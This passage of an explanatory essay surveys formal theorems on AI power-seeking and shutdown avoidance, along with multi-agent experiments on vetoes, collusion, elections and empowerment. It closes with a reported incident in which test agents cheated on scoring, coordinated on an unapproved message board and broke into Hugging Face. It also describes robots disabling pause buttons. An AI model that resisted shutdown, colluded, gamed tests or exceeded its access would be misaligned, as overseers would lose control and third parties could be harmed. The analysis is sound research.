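An agent with no preclusive power can also have more POWER than an agent that has it. An official who cannot stop a launch but can choose among ten launch times has a POWER of 10/11, while a guard who can only allow or stop a launch at a fixed time has a POWER of 2/3. If the modeller treated all ten launch times as one state, the official's POWER would drop to 1/2, but the official still could not block the launch. POWER changes because it depends on how many different states an agent can bring about, whereas preclusive power is the ability to block one outcome, however many states that outcome covers.

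### Why most goals favour more options

Turner and colleagues count the goals for which an action is best, because an average over goals does not show what an agent with a particular goal will do. Suppose going left leads to end state A, while going right leads to a choice between B and C. Swapping the rewards of A and B turns any goal that makes left best into one that makes right best. Each goal that makes left best can therefore be paired with one that makes right best, and some goals that make right best remain unpaired. If the three rewards differ, there are six ways to assign them to the states, and right is best in four.

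The argument works whenever the options one action leaves open include a copy of those another leaves open, with different states in the same roles. One can start from any goal and compare the ways of assigning its rewards to states, so the rewards need not be uniformly random. Turner and colleagues apply this to being switched off, which leaves an agent in one state forever. If an agent cares only about its long-run average reward, most goals favour staying on, provided there are other states in which it could settle. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most ways of rewarding states would make it best to avoid the ghosts, even though few of those rewards resemble the game's real score.

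"Most" here means most of the ways of assigning rewards, each counted once. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good goals rather than picking them at random, but think it may be hard to find a goal that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

An action that leads to a state with more POWER is also not always better for most goals. In an example from Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first action is best for only a third of goals. For the others, it is a detour because a more direct route is available.

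### When other agents respond

In this model, the rest of the world does not react to the agent's plans. Stavrianos and Turner extended POWER to several agents in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021). Each player has a randomly chosen goal and a strategy. A player's POWER is the reward it could expect from the best reply to the other players' strategies, averaged over its possible goals.

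The theorem covers games in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. In these games, the players' POWERs add up to at least that total, and they equal it only in a Nash equilibrium, where every player is already making a best reply. The coin game, in which player 1 gets 1 if the coins match and player 2 gets 1 if they differ, illustrates why.

| How they play | POWER of player 1 | POWER of player 2 | Sum |
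|---|---|---|---|
| Both toss their coins | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Player 1 always shows heads, player 2 tosses | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 |
| Both always show heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A player's mistakes add to the opponent's POWER. As both players improve, they make fewer mistakes, until one can gain POWER only at the other's expense. Stavrianos calls this "power-scarcity" and expects it to be common in games with several agents. But the theorem assumes the players are already in direct conflict, so it does not show that agents with unrelated goals would come into conflict.

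POWER in this sense is also weaker than blocking power. In the last row, player 2 has a POWER of 1 because player 1 is predictable, but still cannot enforce a mismatch.

If all players have identical rewards, Stavrianos suspects that each has as much POWER as it would in the best case. This requires the players to coordinate well. Suppose W and S can save the king only if exactly one of them drops a pill, and each tosses a coin to decide whether to drop one. Neither can improve the king's chances by changing strategy alone, so each has a POWER of 1/2 instead of 1.

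Power need not be scarce among people who defer to one another. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any toppings another suggested. Each friend can determine the order, so they all have absolute power over it at once. Tarsney expects power to become at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer.

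### Two agents in a maze

In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) tested whether agents with unrelated goals would compete. They placed two simulated agents in a maze of 31 cells, with H representing a human and A representing a fast-learning AI. H first learned the best strategy for each of many random goals while A moved at random. Harris and Suo then froze H's strategies and trained A against them. Finally, they calculated both agents' POWER for every pair of positions and checked whether pairs that were good for one agent were bad for the other.

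They did this for short-sighted (γ = 0.1) and far-sighted (γ = 0.99) agents, with and without a rule against the agents occupying the same cell. The table gives the correlation between the agents' POWERs.

| Agents | May share a cell | May not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, although the agents' goals were independent. For example, H generally had less POWER when A stood at a junction than when A stood in a dead end.

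Forbidding the agents to share a cell had opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents. Short-sighted agents both lost POWER when they stood next to each other, so they had a common interest in keeping apart. But a far-sighted A could trap H in a dead-end corridor by standing in the way. A's POWER was highest in positions that let it do this, including one two steps away from where it could block the exit. This effect appeared quite abruptly once γ rose above about 0.9. Blocking is valuable here for many different goals, and A benefits from being close to a blocking position before it blocks anything.

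In an earlier part of the same series, Harris calls the results direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence. But the design makes conflict likely, because the rewards depended on both agents' positions and so gave each agent preferences about where the other stood. If each had cared only about its own position and they could share cells, neither would have affected the other's POWER, and there would have been no correlation. H also could not adapt its strategies to A after training. Harris and Suo describe their conclusions as based on examples, not on a systematic study.

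### From random goals to trained agents

A trained system may not act optimally, and its goals are not drawn at random. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) address the first problem by replacing the assumption of optimality with "retargetability", which roughly means that changing a decision-maker's goal can redirect its choices towards the larger set of options. They show that retargetability is enough to produce a tendency to seek power in a range of decision procedures, including some that learn from experience.

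Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address the second problem. They consider only goals under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. The agent then enters a new situation, where it can shut down or continue. Their argument again relies on swapping rewards:

1. Take a goal that fits the training data and makes shutting down best.
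2. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent could reach and revisit.
3. The new goal makes continuing best, because the agent can collect the higher reward repeatedly.
4. Neither state occurred in training, so the new goal fits the training data equally well.

If there are n suitable states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour continuing. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90 per cent if n is 9.

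Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like future work to relax. The agent must learn a goal, and every goal that fits the training data must be equally likely. The agent must not be able to reach any state seen in training from the new situation. There must be finitely many states and actions, the agent must care enough about the future, and rewards must not be negative. This last assumption matters because an agent that expected mostly negative rewards might prefer to shut down.

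The assumption that goals are equally likely is the most doubtful, because it means that training provides no evidence about what the agent will value in unfamiliar states. Agents do sometimes learn the wrong goal. In the game CoinRun, an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the end still ran to the end when researchers moved the coin. But this goal was closely related to the intended one, whereas a random goal usually would not be. The theorem therefore shows that training data alone may not rule out power-seeking, but not how likely real training is to produce it.

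Turner has since criticised the assumption that a reward function specifies an agent's goal. In a note added to the post with Stavrianos, he argues that rewards shape a system's internal workings during training, but that the trained system does not necessarily try to obtain them.

### Wanting power and pursuing it

Even an agent for whom power would be useful may not pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that he thinks people often run together:

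- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Arguments for catastrophe depend on the third claim, and he finds that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish it. A system can have slightly wrong goals without being willing to sacrifice humanity for them.

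Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This shows that a system need not interpret a goal as crudely as some thought experiments suppose. But a model's answer in conversation is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent with access to tools.

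Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power but do not destroy all their rivals, perhaps partly because they care a little about people elsewhere. Likewise, an agent might accept a veto if offered one but be unwilling to harm anybody to get it.

#### How strong the bias is

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also assumes random desires and finds that rational agents would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving their present desires. According to Tarsney, Gallow does not count power-seeking among the genuinely convergent goals. Gallow also warns that the thesis becomes trivial if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, because power is then useful by definition.

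A bias can exist but be too small to help much in predicting what one particular agent will do. Suppose an agent can choose A or B for certain, or toss a coin between C and D, and it values each of the four at a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is the best option with probability 7/24, or about 29 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if there were no bias.

The bias towards preserving desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because it concerns the means to the goals an agent has, and an agent that drops a goal no longer has it. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and doubts that existing accounts support the thesis's more alarming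 conclusions.

#### When power attracts an agent

Tarsney defends part of the thesis for agents that maximise expected value and whose goals are unknown, so that no outcome is more likely than another to be one the agent favours. If one position offers every option that another does and more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends the agent's options in every direction, as money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would even take some risk to get it.

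Most real choices open some options and close others, and the path with more options is then not always the more likely choice. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down allows a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down if it prefers outcome 2. An agent with random preferences is equally likely to do either, because both lotteries on the lower path are better than going up only for agents that prefer outcome 2.

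Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which position a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof compares two positions in a case with four outcomes, where one gives the agent roughly a veto and the other roughly the power to promote an outcome. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

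| Agent's goal | Value of ruling one out | Value of promoting one |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Average over uniformly random goals | 3/5 | 3/5 |

An agent that is content with most outcomes but fears one would rather have the power to block it, while an agent that wants one particular outcome would rather have the power to promote it. Both positions have the same average value, so we can't use the average to predict which one an agent would choose. To predict that agents will seek blocking positions, we need to know something about their goals, in particular whether there are a few outcomes they badly want to avoid.

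Absolute power is different because it includes both abilities. Whatever its goal, an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could do at least as well as it could in any other position. Tarsney concludes that the thesis is most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and may be much less informative about agents in a world with many powerful rivals. He adds that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking by the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry.

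### What a coalition needs besides a motive

These results apply to b and c if one program controls both, since the pair then has one goal and one plan. If a always holds in q0, b and c can only wait, and their POWER as a single agent is 1/2. In q2, they can choose whether there is a launch, so their POWER is 2/3. If b and c are separate agents, they may not seek power just because it would be useful to the pair.

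A minimal blocking coalition needs every member to block an outcome, so all of them must want to block it, though their goals can otherwise differ. If two agents are each as likely to prefer a launch as to oppose it, and their preferences are independent, the probability that both oppose it is 1/4. For a coalition of ten, the probability that all oppose it is 1/1,024. A larger coalition is therefore less likely to use its veto, unless its members have similar goals because, for example, they are copies of one system.

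Each member must also gain enough to be willing to take part. Suppose the veto is worth 3 units to each of b and c, but acquiring it would use resources worth 1 unit to b and 4 units to c. Together they gain 1, but c loses 1. If b transfers between 1 and 2 units to c, both are better off, but b needs something it can transfer, and c needs some assurance that b will transfer it. Members may also gain by leaving later.

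Finally, each member of the coalition must trust the others to do their part. Suppose b wants to prevent a launch, and a asks whether b would like the transfer to go ahead. If there is a 0.7 probability that a would never launch, and a 0.6 probability that c would always refuse in q2, b should ask a to keep control. If b's veto depended on nine partners, each independently 95 per cent reliable, it would work with a probability of only about 63 per cent. A single agent would not face this problem, because it could rely on its own later choices.

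Even a united coalition may need an outsider with its own goals, as b and c need a. If a's rewards for the four states are random and b and c would always refuse a launch, a prefers to end in q2 under only a quarter of its possible goals. The reason b and c have to seek control is therefore usually also a reason for a to keep it, so b and c may have to offer something in return.

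## Experiments and incidents with groups of AI agents

Researchers have studied how groups of AI agents behave in simulated kitchens, mazes, fisheries and economies. Few of these experiments were designed to examine how agents acquire blocking power. To apply the results to that question, readers need to ask whether any agent could have secured the outcome alone, whether the group reached a state in which one could, and which agents took the steps that led there.

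### Training agents to limit each other's power

Reinforcement learning trains agents by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. When several agents learn to cooperate in this way, the most rewarding routine may be one that any of them could ruin. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure this weakness and penalise it. They define agent j's power over agent i as the largest loss of expected reward that j could cause i by changing its action for one step, while everyone otherwise behaves as usual. With two agents, each then maximises

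task reward − λ × (the other agent's power over it, added up over all steps).

The number λ sets how much reward an agent should give up for safety. Suppose an agent can choose X or Y. X gives a reward of 3, but another agent can reduce it to 0 with a hostile move, while Y always gives 2. Choosing X gives the other agent power equal to the 3 it can take away, so X is worth 3 − 3λ. Y is therefore the better choice when λ is above 1/3.

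The main test has two cooks, one who can get only onions and one who can get only tomatoes. Each has a private pot, and they share a nearer one. If one cook uses the shared pot and the other a private one, they make nine soups, but either can spoil a soup in the shared pot by adding the wrong ingredient. If both use their private pots, they make eight. In a second version, mixing ingredients causes an explosion and a loss of 100,000 points.

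Li and Dennis compared agents trained only on the task with agents trained in two other ways, using five runs for each. One method subtracts the penalty from the reward directly. The other lets an adversary occasionally choose the partner's action during training.

| Version | Training | Task reward | Power over each cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kitchen, λ = 0.25 | task only | 104.9 | 217 and 204 |
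| | direct penalty | 94.4 | 86 and 77 |
| | occasional sabotage | 94.2 | 118 and 71 |
| Explosions, λ = 0.0001 | task only | 104.7 | 139,950 and 242,364 |
| | direct penalty | 94.2 | 138 and 132 |
| | occasional sabotage | 105.0 | 297,351 and 78,370 |

In the ordinary kitchen, both methods lowered the reward by about 10 per cent and greatly reduced each cook's power over the other. In the kitchen with explosions, only the direct penalty worked. The adversary acted with a probability of 0.0001 per step, and an episode had 105 steps, so the cooks experienced sabotage in about one of every 95 episodes.

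The penalty has to apply in every state. If it applied only at the start, agents would stop protecting themselves as soon as one of them failed and go back to depending on it.

When two cooks share a pot, either can block the other's soup without help. The trained cooks reduce this power by choosing a different routine. But the measure of this power covers only a single change of action, after which the agent returns to its usual behaviour. If sabotage took two unusual actions in a row, the measure could be 0 until the agent had taken the first. It can therefore miss power that an agent has yet to acquire. Li and Dennis leave longer deviations to future work.

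### Measuring what people can still do

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) examines how an assistant trained to help one person affects a bystander. It measures the bystander's "empowerment", the amount of information that the bystander's next three actions give about the resulting state. Empowerment is 2 bits if four equally likely series of actions lead to four different states, and 0 if they all lead to the same state. It measures how much the bystander can affect what happens, and can be calculated without knowing what the bystander wants.

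The simulation takes place on a grid of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander had less empowerment with a trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

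| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| move any box | 31% | 58% |
| move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the figure was 96 per cent because the assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal, and so learned to freeze the bystander. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment had less reason to do this, because its calculations were already based on a bystander who moved at random.

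The middle figures, 27 and 31 per cent, are harder to interpret because the formal definition counts any fall in the bystander's empowerment, however small. If random variation in the estimates can register as a fall, an assistant with no real effect would score about 50 per cent. The two figures would then suggest that the assistant helped the bystander more often than it did harm.

The assistant that can freeze the bystander can block it from the start, but one that can only push boxes has to acquire a blocking position. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Reaching that position took several steps, and the bystander didn't learn to respond. The assistant had no objective concerning the bystander, so an agent can block someone without seeking to.

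Training the assistant to increase the user's and bystander's combined empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced it. It made no significant difference in the rest. The change also reduced the user's reward.

#### A robot that opens a door

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose training AI systems to increase human power directly. Their measure is

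power in bits = log₂ X, where X is the sum, over all possible goals, of the squared probability of reaching each goal.

Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses with four different outcomes between them can reach each outcome with a probability of at most 1/2. X, the sum of the squares of these probabilities, is then 4 × 1/4 = 1, so power is 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities therefore gives a higher measure of power when choices lead reliably to particular outcomes.

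To compare groups of people, the robot tries to keep the sum of 1/X over everyone low. If one person goes from two certain options to one, their term rises from 1/2 to 1. Giving more options to someone else who already has two lowers the sum by less than 1/2, so it never makes up for the loss.

In the experiment, a simulated human stands behind a locked door, and the robot does not know where the human wants to go. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the method can work in a small maze. The main text gives no comparison with a robot trained on another objective, so the results do not show whether the method works better than an alternative.

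Like b and c in the launch example, the human gains power only because another agent takes every necessary step.

Yet a robot that increases human power may deny people a particular veto. In a theoretical analysis, Heitzig and Potham predict that the robot would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help. If it estimated that its help was very useful, it might also disable a pause button. People could then achieve more goals on average but be less able to stop the robot. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) develops the measure of human power further but leaves empirical tests to a companion paper.

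### Language models that elect an allocator

Language-model agents can negotiate in words and use tools, so researchers can put them under rules that resemble real institutions. *AI Agent Economics*, by Zhang and Shang (2026), reports the experiment most relevant to acquired power. They ran 24 small worlds, each with six agents based on GPT or DeepSeek models, for 25 simulated days. Agents began with 38 units of energy and used 3 a day, so an agent that gained no energy could last at most 13 days. Each day had three tasks, which gave 14, 22 or 34 units to agents who received and solved them.

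In six worlds, the agents elected an allocator who assigned the tasks. In six others, they held the same elections, but the winner had no authority and the system assigned the tasks at random. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of authority from the effect of elections.

In the worlds where the election winner allocated tasks, agents promised access to tasks ten times and traded a vote for a task three times. Neither happened in the worlds where the winner had no power. Elsewhere in the records, one candidate promised another agent a task in return for support, won, and gave all three tasks to others. It later admitted breaking the promise.

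Authority also made the agents more unequal. Zhang and Shang measure inequality by averaging two Gini coefficients, one for access to tasks and one for energy, where 0 means perfect equality. The average was 0.085 higher with an allocator, with the energy coefficient 0.149 higher and the access coefficient 0.020 higher. Allocators gave themselves more work, but the longest time any agent went without a task was 1.5 days shorter than under random assignment. The result only just met the preset significance threshold. Of the 400 ways of dividing the worlds between the two conditions, 10 would give a difference at least as large.

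The need to survive does not fully explain why the agents competed for office. Tasks supplied the energy they needed to continue, so the contests could be read as instrumental power-seeking. However, Zhang and Shang also ran four worlds in which energy no longer affected whether agents could continue. Transfers of energy fell to 1, from 41 in matched worlds, but agents still competed for office, with 36 promises of access and five exchanges of a vote for a task. The models may have valued the tasks themselves or followed patterns of electoral behaviour learned from human writing. The increase in promises over the matched worlds came entirely from the DeepSeek agents, so it may not be typical of other models.

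### Laws that remove a member

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gives five agents a shared fishery and lets them pass binding laws by majority vote. A law can limit catches, redistribute savings or expel a member. Each condition had 40 runs, five for each of eight models. The comparison groups could talk but not pass laws.

When fish were plentiful, the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without an agent starving rose from 52.5 per cent without laws to 75 per cent with them. This difference is no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. When the lake could not support all five agents, the share was 0 per cent without laws and 2.5 per cent with them.

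Agents often proposed expelling someone but rarely voted for it. Laws whose preview named a victim made up 16.9 per cent of all proposals, but only 1.6 per cent of these laws passed. In another condition, one agent could enact laws without a vote. Every expulsion it proposed took effect, yet the group survived without starvation in only 15 per cent of runs. Giving the group a reserve of 100 units raised the figure to 27.5 per cent, mostly because the agents shared out the reserve and kept all five members.

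Rehm then replayed a single law under different conditions, collecting 2,382 usable votes. When the law would expel a named agent immediately, 8 per cent of votes favoured it. When the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis and the preview did not show it, 55 per cent did. Showing voters the full code did not eliminate this difference, although most of them described the expulsion in their own words. Agents may therefore approve an early step towards an outcome they would reject if someone proposed it directly.

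Expelling an agent can also give two of the remaining agents a veto, as in the body with powers 3, 4, 5 and 10. Blocking a majority vote takes three of five voters but only two of four.

The votes are weak evidence of stable preferences. Adding a sentence to the prompt could raise support for an agent's own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent. In *NomicLaw* (2025), where language models propose and vote on legal rules, agents changed their vote in 58 per cent of rounds on average, so a bloc that can pass a rule in one round may no longer exist in the next.

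### Private channels and shared conventions

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that are supposed to cooperate, such as hospital agents arranging patient transfers. It defines collusion as coordination by some of the agents that steers the system away from its intended goal. One measure of collusion is how far the group's result falls short of what it would otherwise achieve. Another language model reads the agents' messages and judges whether they are colluding.

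To see whether agents would collude without being told to, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel in addition to the public one. Most of the 19 models showed some tendency to collude. Agents given a hidden objective often planned to collude but then chose harmless actions, so messages alone can make collusion look more effective than it is.

A worse result does not prove collusion either, because a private conversation might also distract agents or give them a poor plan. Nakamura and colleagues give an example of unprompted collusion in which an agent claims a task and suggests that its partner avoid duplicating it, though they describe the language as fairly benign. A private channel changes what the two agents can agree on, but not which results they could enforce by acting together.

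Agents can also influence a group without holding office or forming a coalition. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports games in which agents from different models must agree on a name for something and no name is correct. The stronger model's choice tends to spread. The proposed explanation is that language models repeat whatever is most common in their memory, and larger models do so more consistently. This influence depends on how the other agents respond, so it does not guarantee that an agent gets its preferred name.

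### What the experiments say about acquired power

The table applies the three questions to the experiments in which the answers are clearest.

| Experiment and outcome | Who could secure it at the start? | Did someone gain the power later? | Who supplied the steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Shang: an agent gets no task | no single agent | the election winner, while in office | the voters |
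| Rehm, majority rule: a member leaves | any three members | no new power needed | none needed |
| Rehm, single ruler: a member leaves | the ruler | no new power needed | the experimenter |
| Yang and colleagues, pushing only: the bystander cannot reach its goal | nobody in the next step | the assistant, in some layouts | the assistant |
| Yang and colleagues, freezing: the bystander cannot move | the assistant | no new power needed | the experimenters |
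| Heitzig and Potham: the human gets through the door | nobody in the next step | the human, once the door is open | the robot |

The elections are the best example of an agent gaining new power through other agents' actions. But they give that power to a single officeholder, under rules the experimenters wrote, who can lose it at the next election. They do not show a coalition working out for itself how to gain a lasting veto.

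The evidence is also thin. Zhang and Shang's main comparison has six worlds in each group, and Heitzig and Potham report five training runs. In *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026), 30 language-model agents can form groups under a leader and leave them. The paper uses five random seeds and reports its results only descriptively. Messages and votes within one simulation influence each other, so even thousands of them cannot be counted as independent observations.

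None of these studies measures acquisition distance in trained agents. Researchers could measure it in the simulated kitchen or the maze, where they know which states each action can lead to, by searching backwards from the blocking positions. A more informative experiment would vary the distance, for example by having agents need one election to gain control of the tasks in some worlds and two in others, with the same benefits at the end. Researchers could then test whether agents pursue distant power less often, and whether voters resist sooner when they know where the elections lead.

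### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' conduct for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly separate agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that was not part of the test, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

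According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days working together to get the scoring system to accept the result. Wijk and colleagues judged that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to understand how the scoring worked.

The incident shows that many agents can share discoveries and work together for days without anyone having set them up as a team. The agents organised their work through a means of communication that nobody had approved, whereas in the experiments researchers supplied the private channel, the election or the procedure for making laws.

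It is less clear how much power the agents acquired. The attack may not have needed all 700, since a few might have managed it alone with more time, and many may have repeated each other's work. There was also no comparison group, so one cannot tell how far the same agents would have got if their environments had really been separate.

Access to a computer system is also different from the power to block an outcome. To show that the agents had a veto, an investigator would have to identify something they could have prevented whatever OpenAI and Hugging Face did, such as the agents' shutdown, and say for how long. The investigator would also have to separate the agents' actions from those of the people running the test, since OpenAI started the agents, gave them their task and placed them in environments from which they could reach one another.
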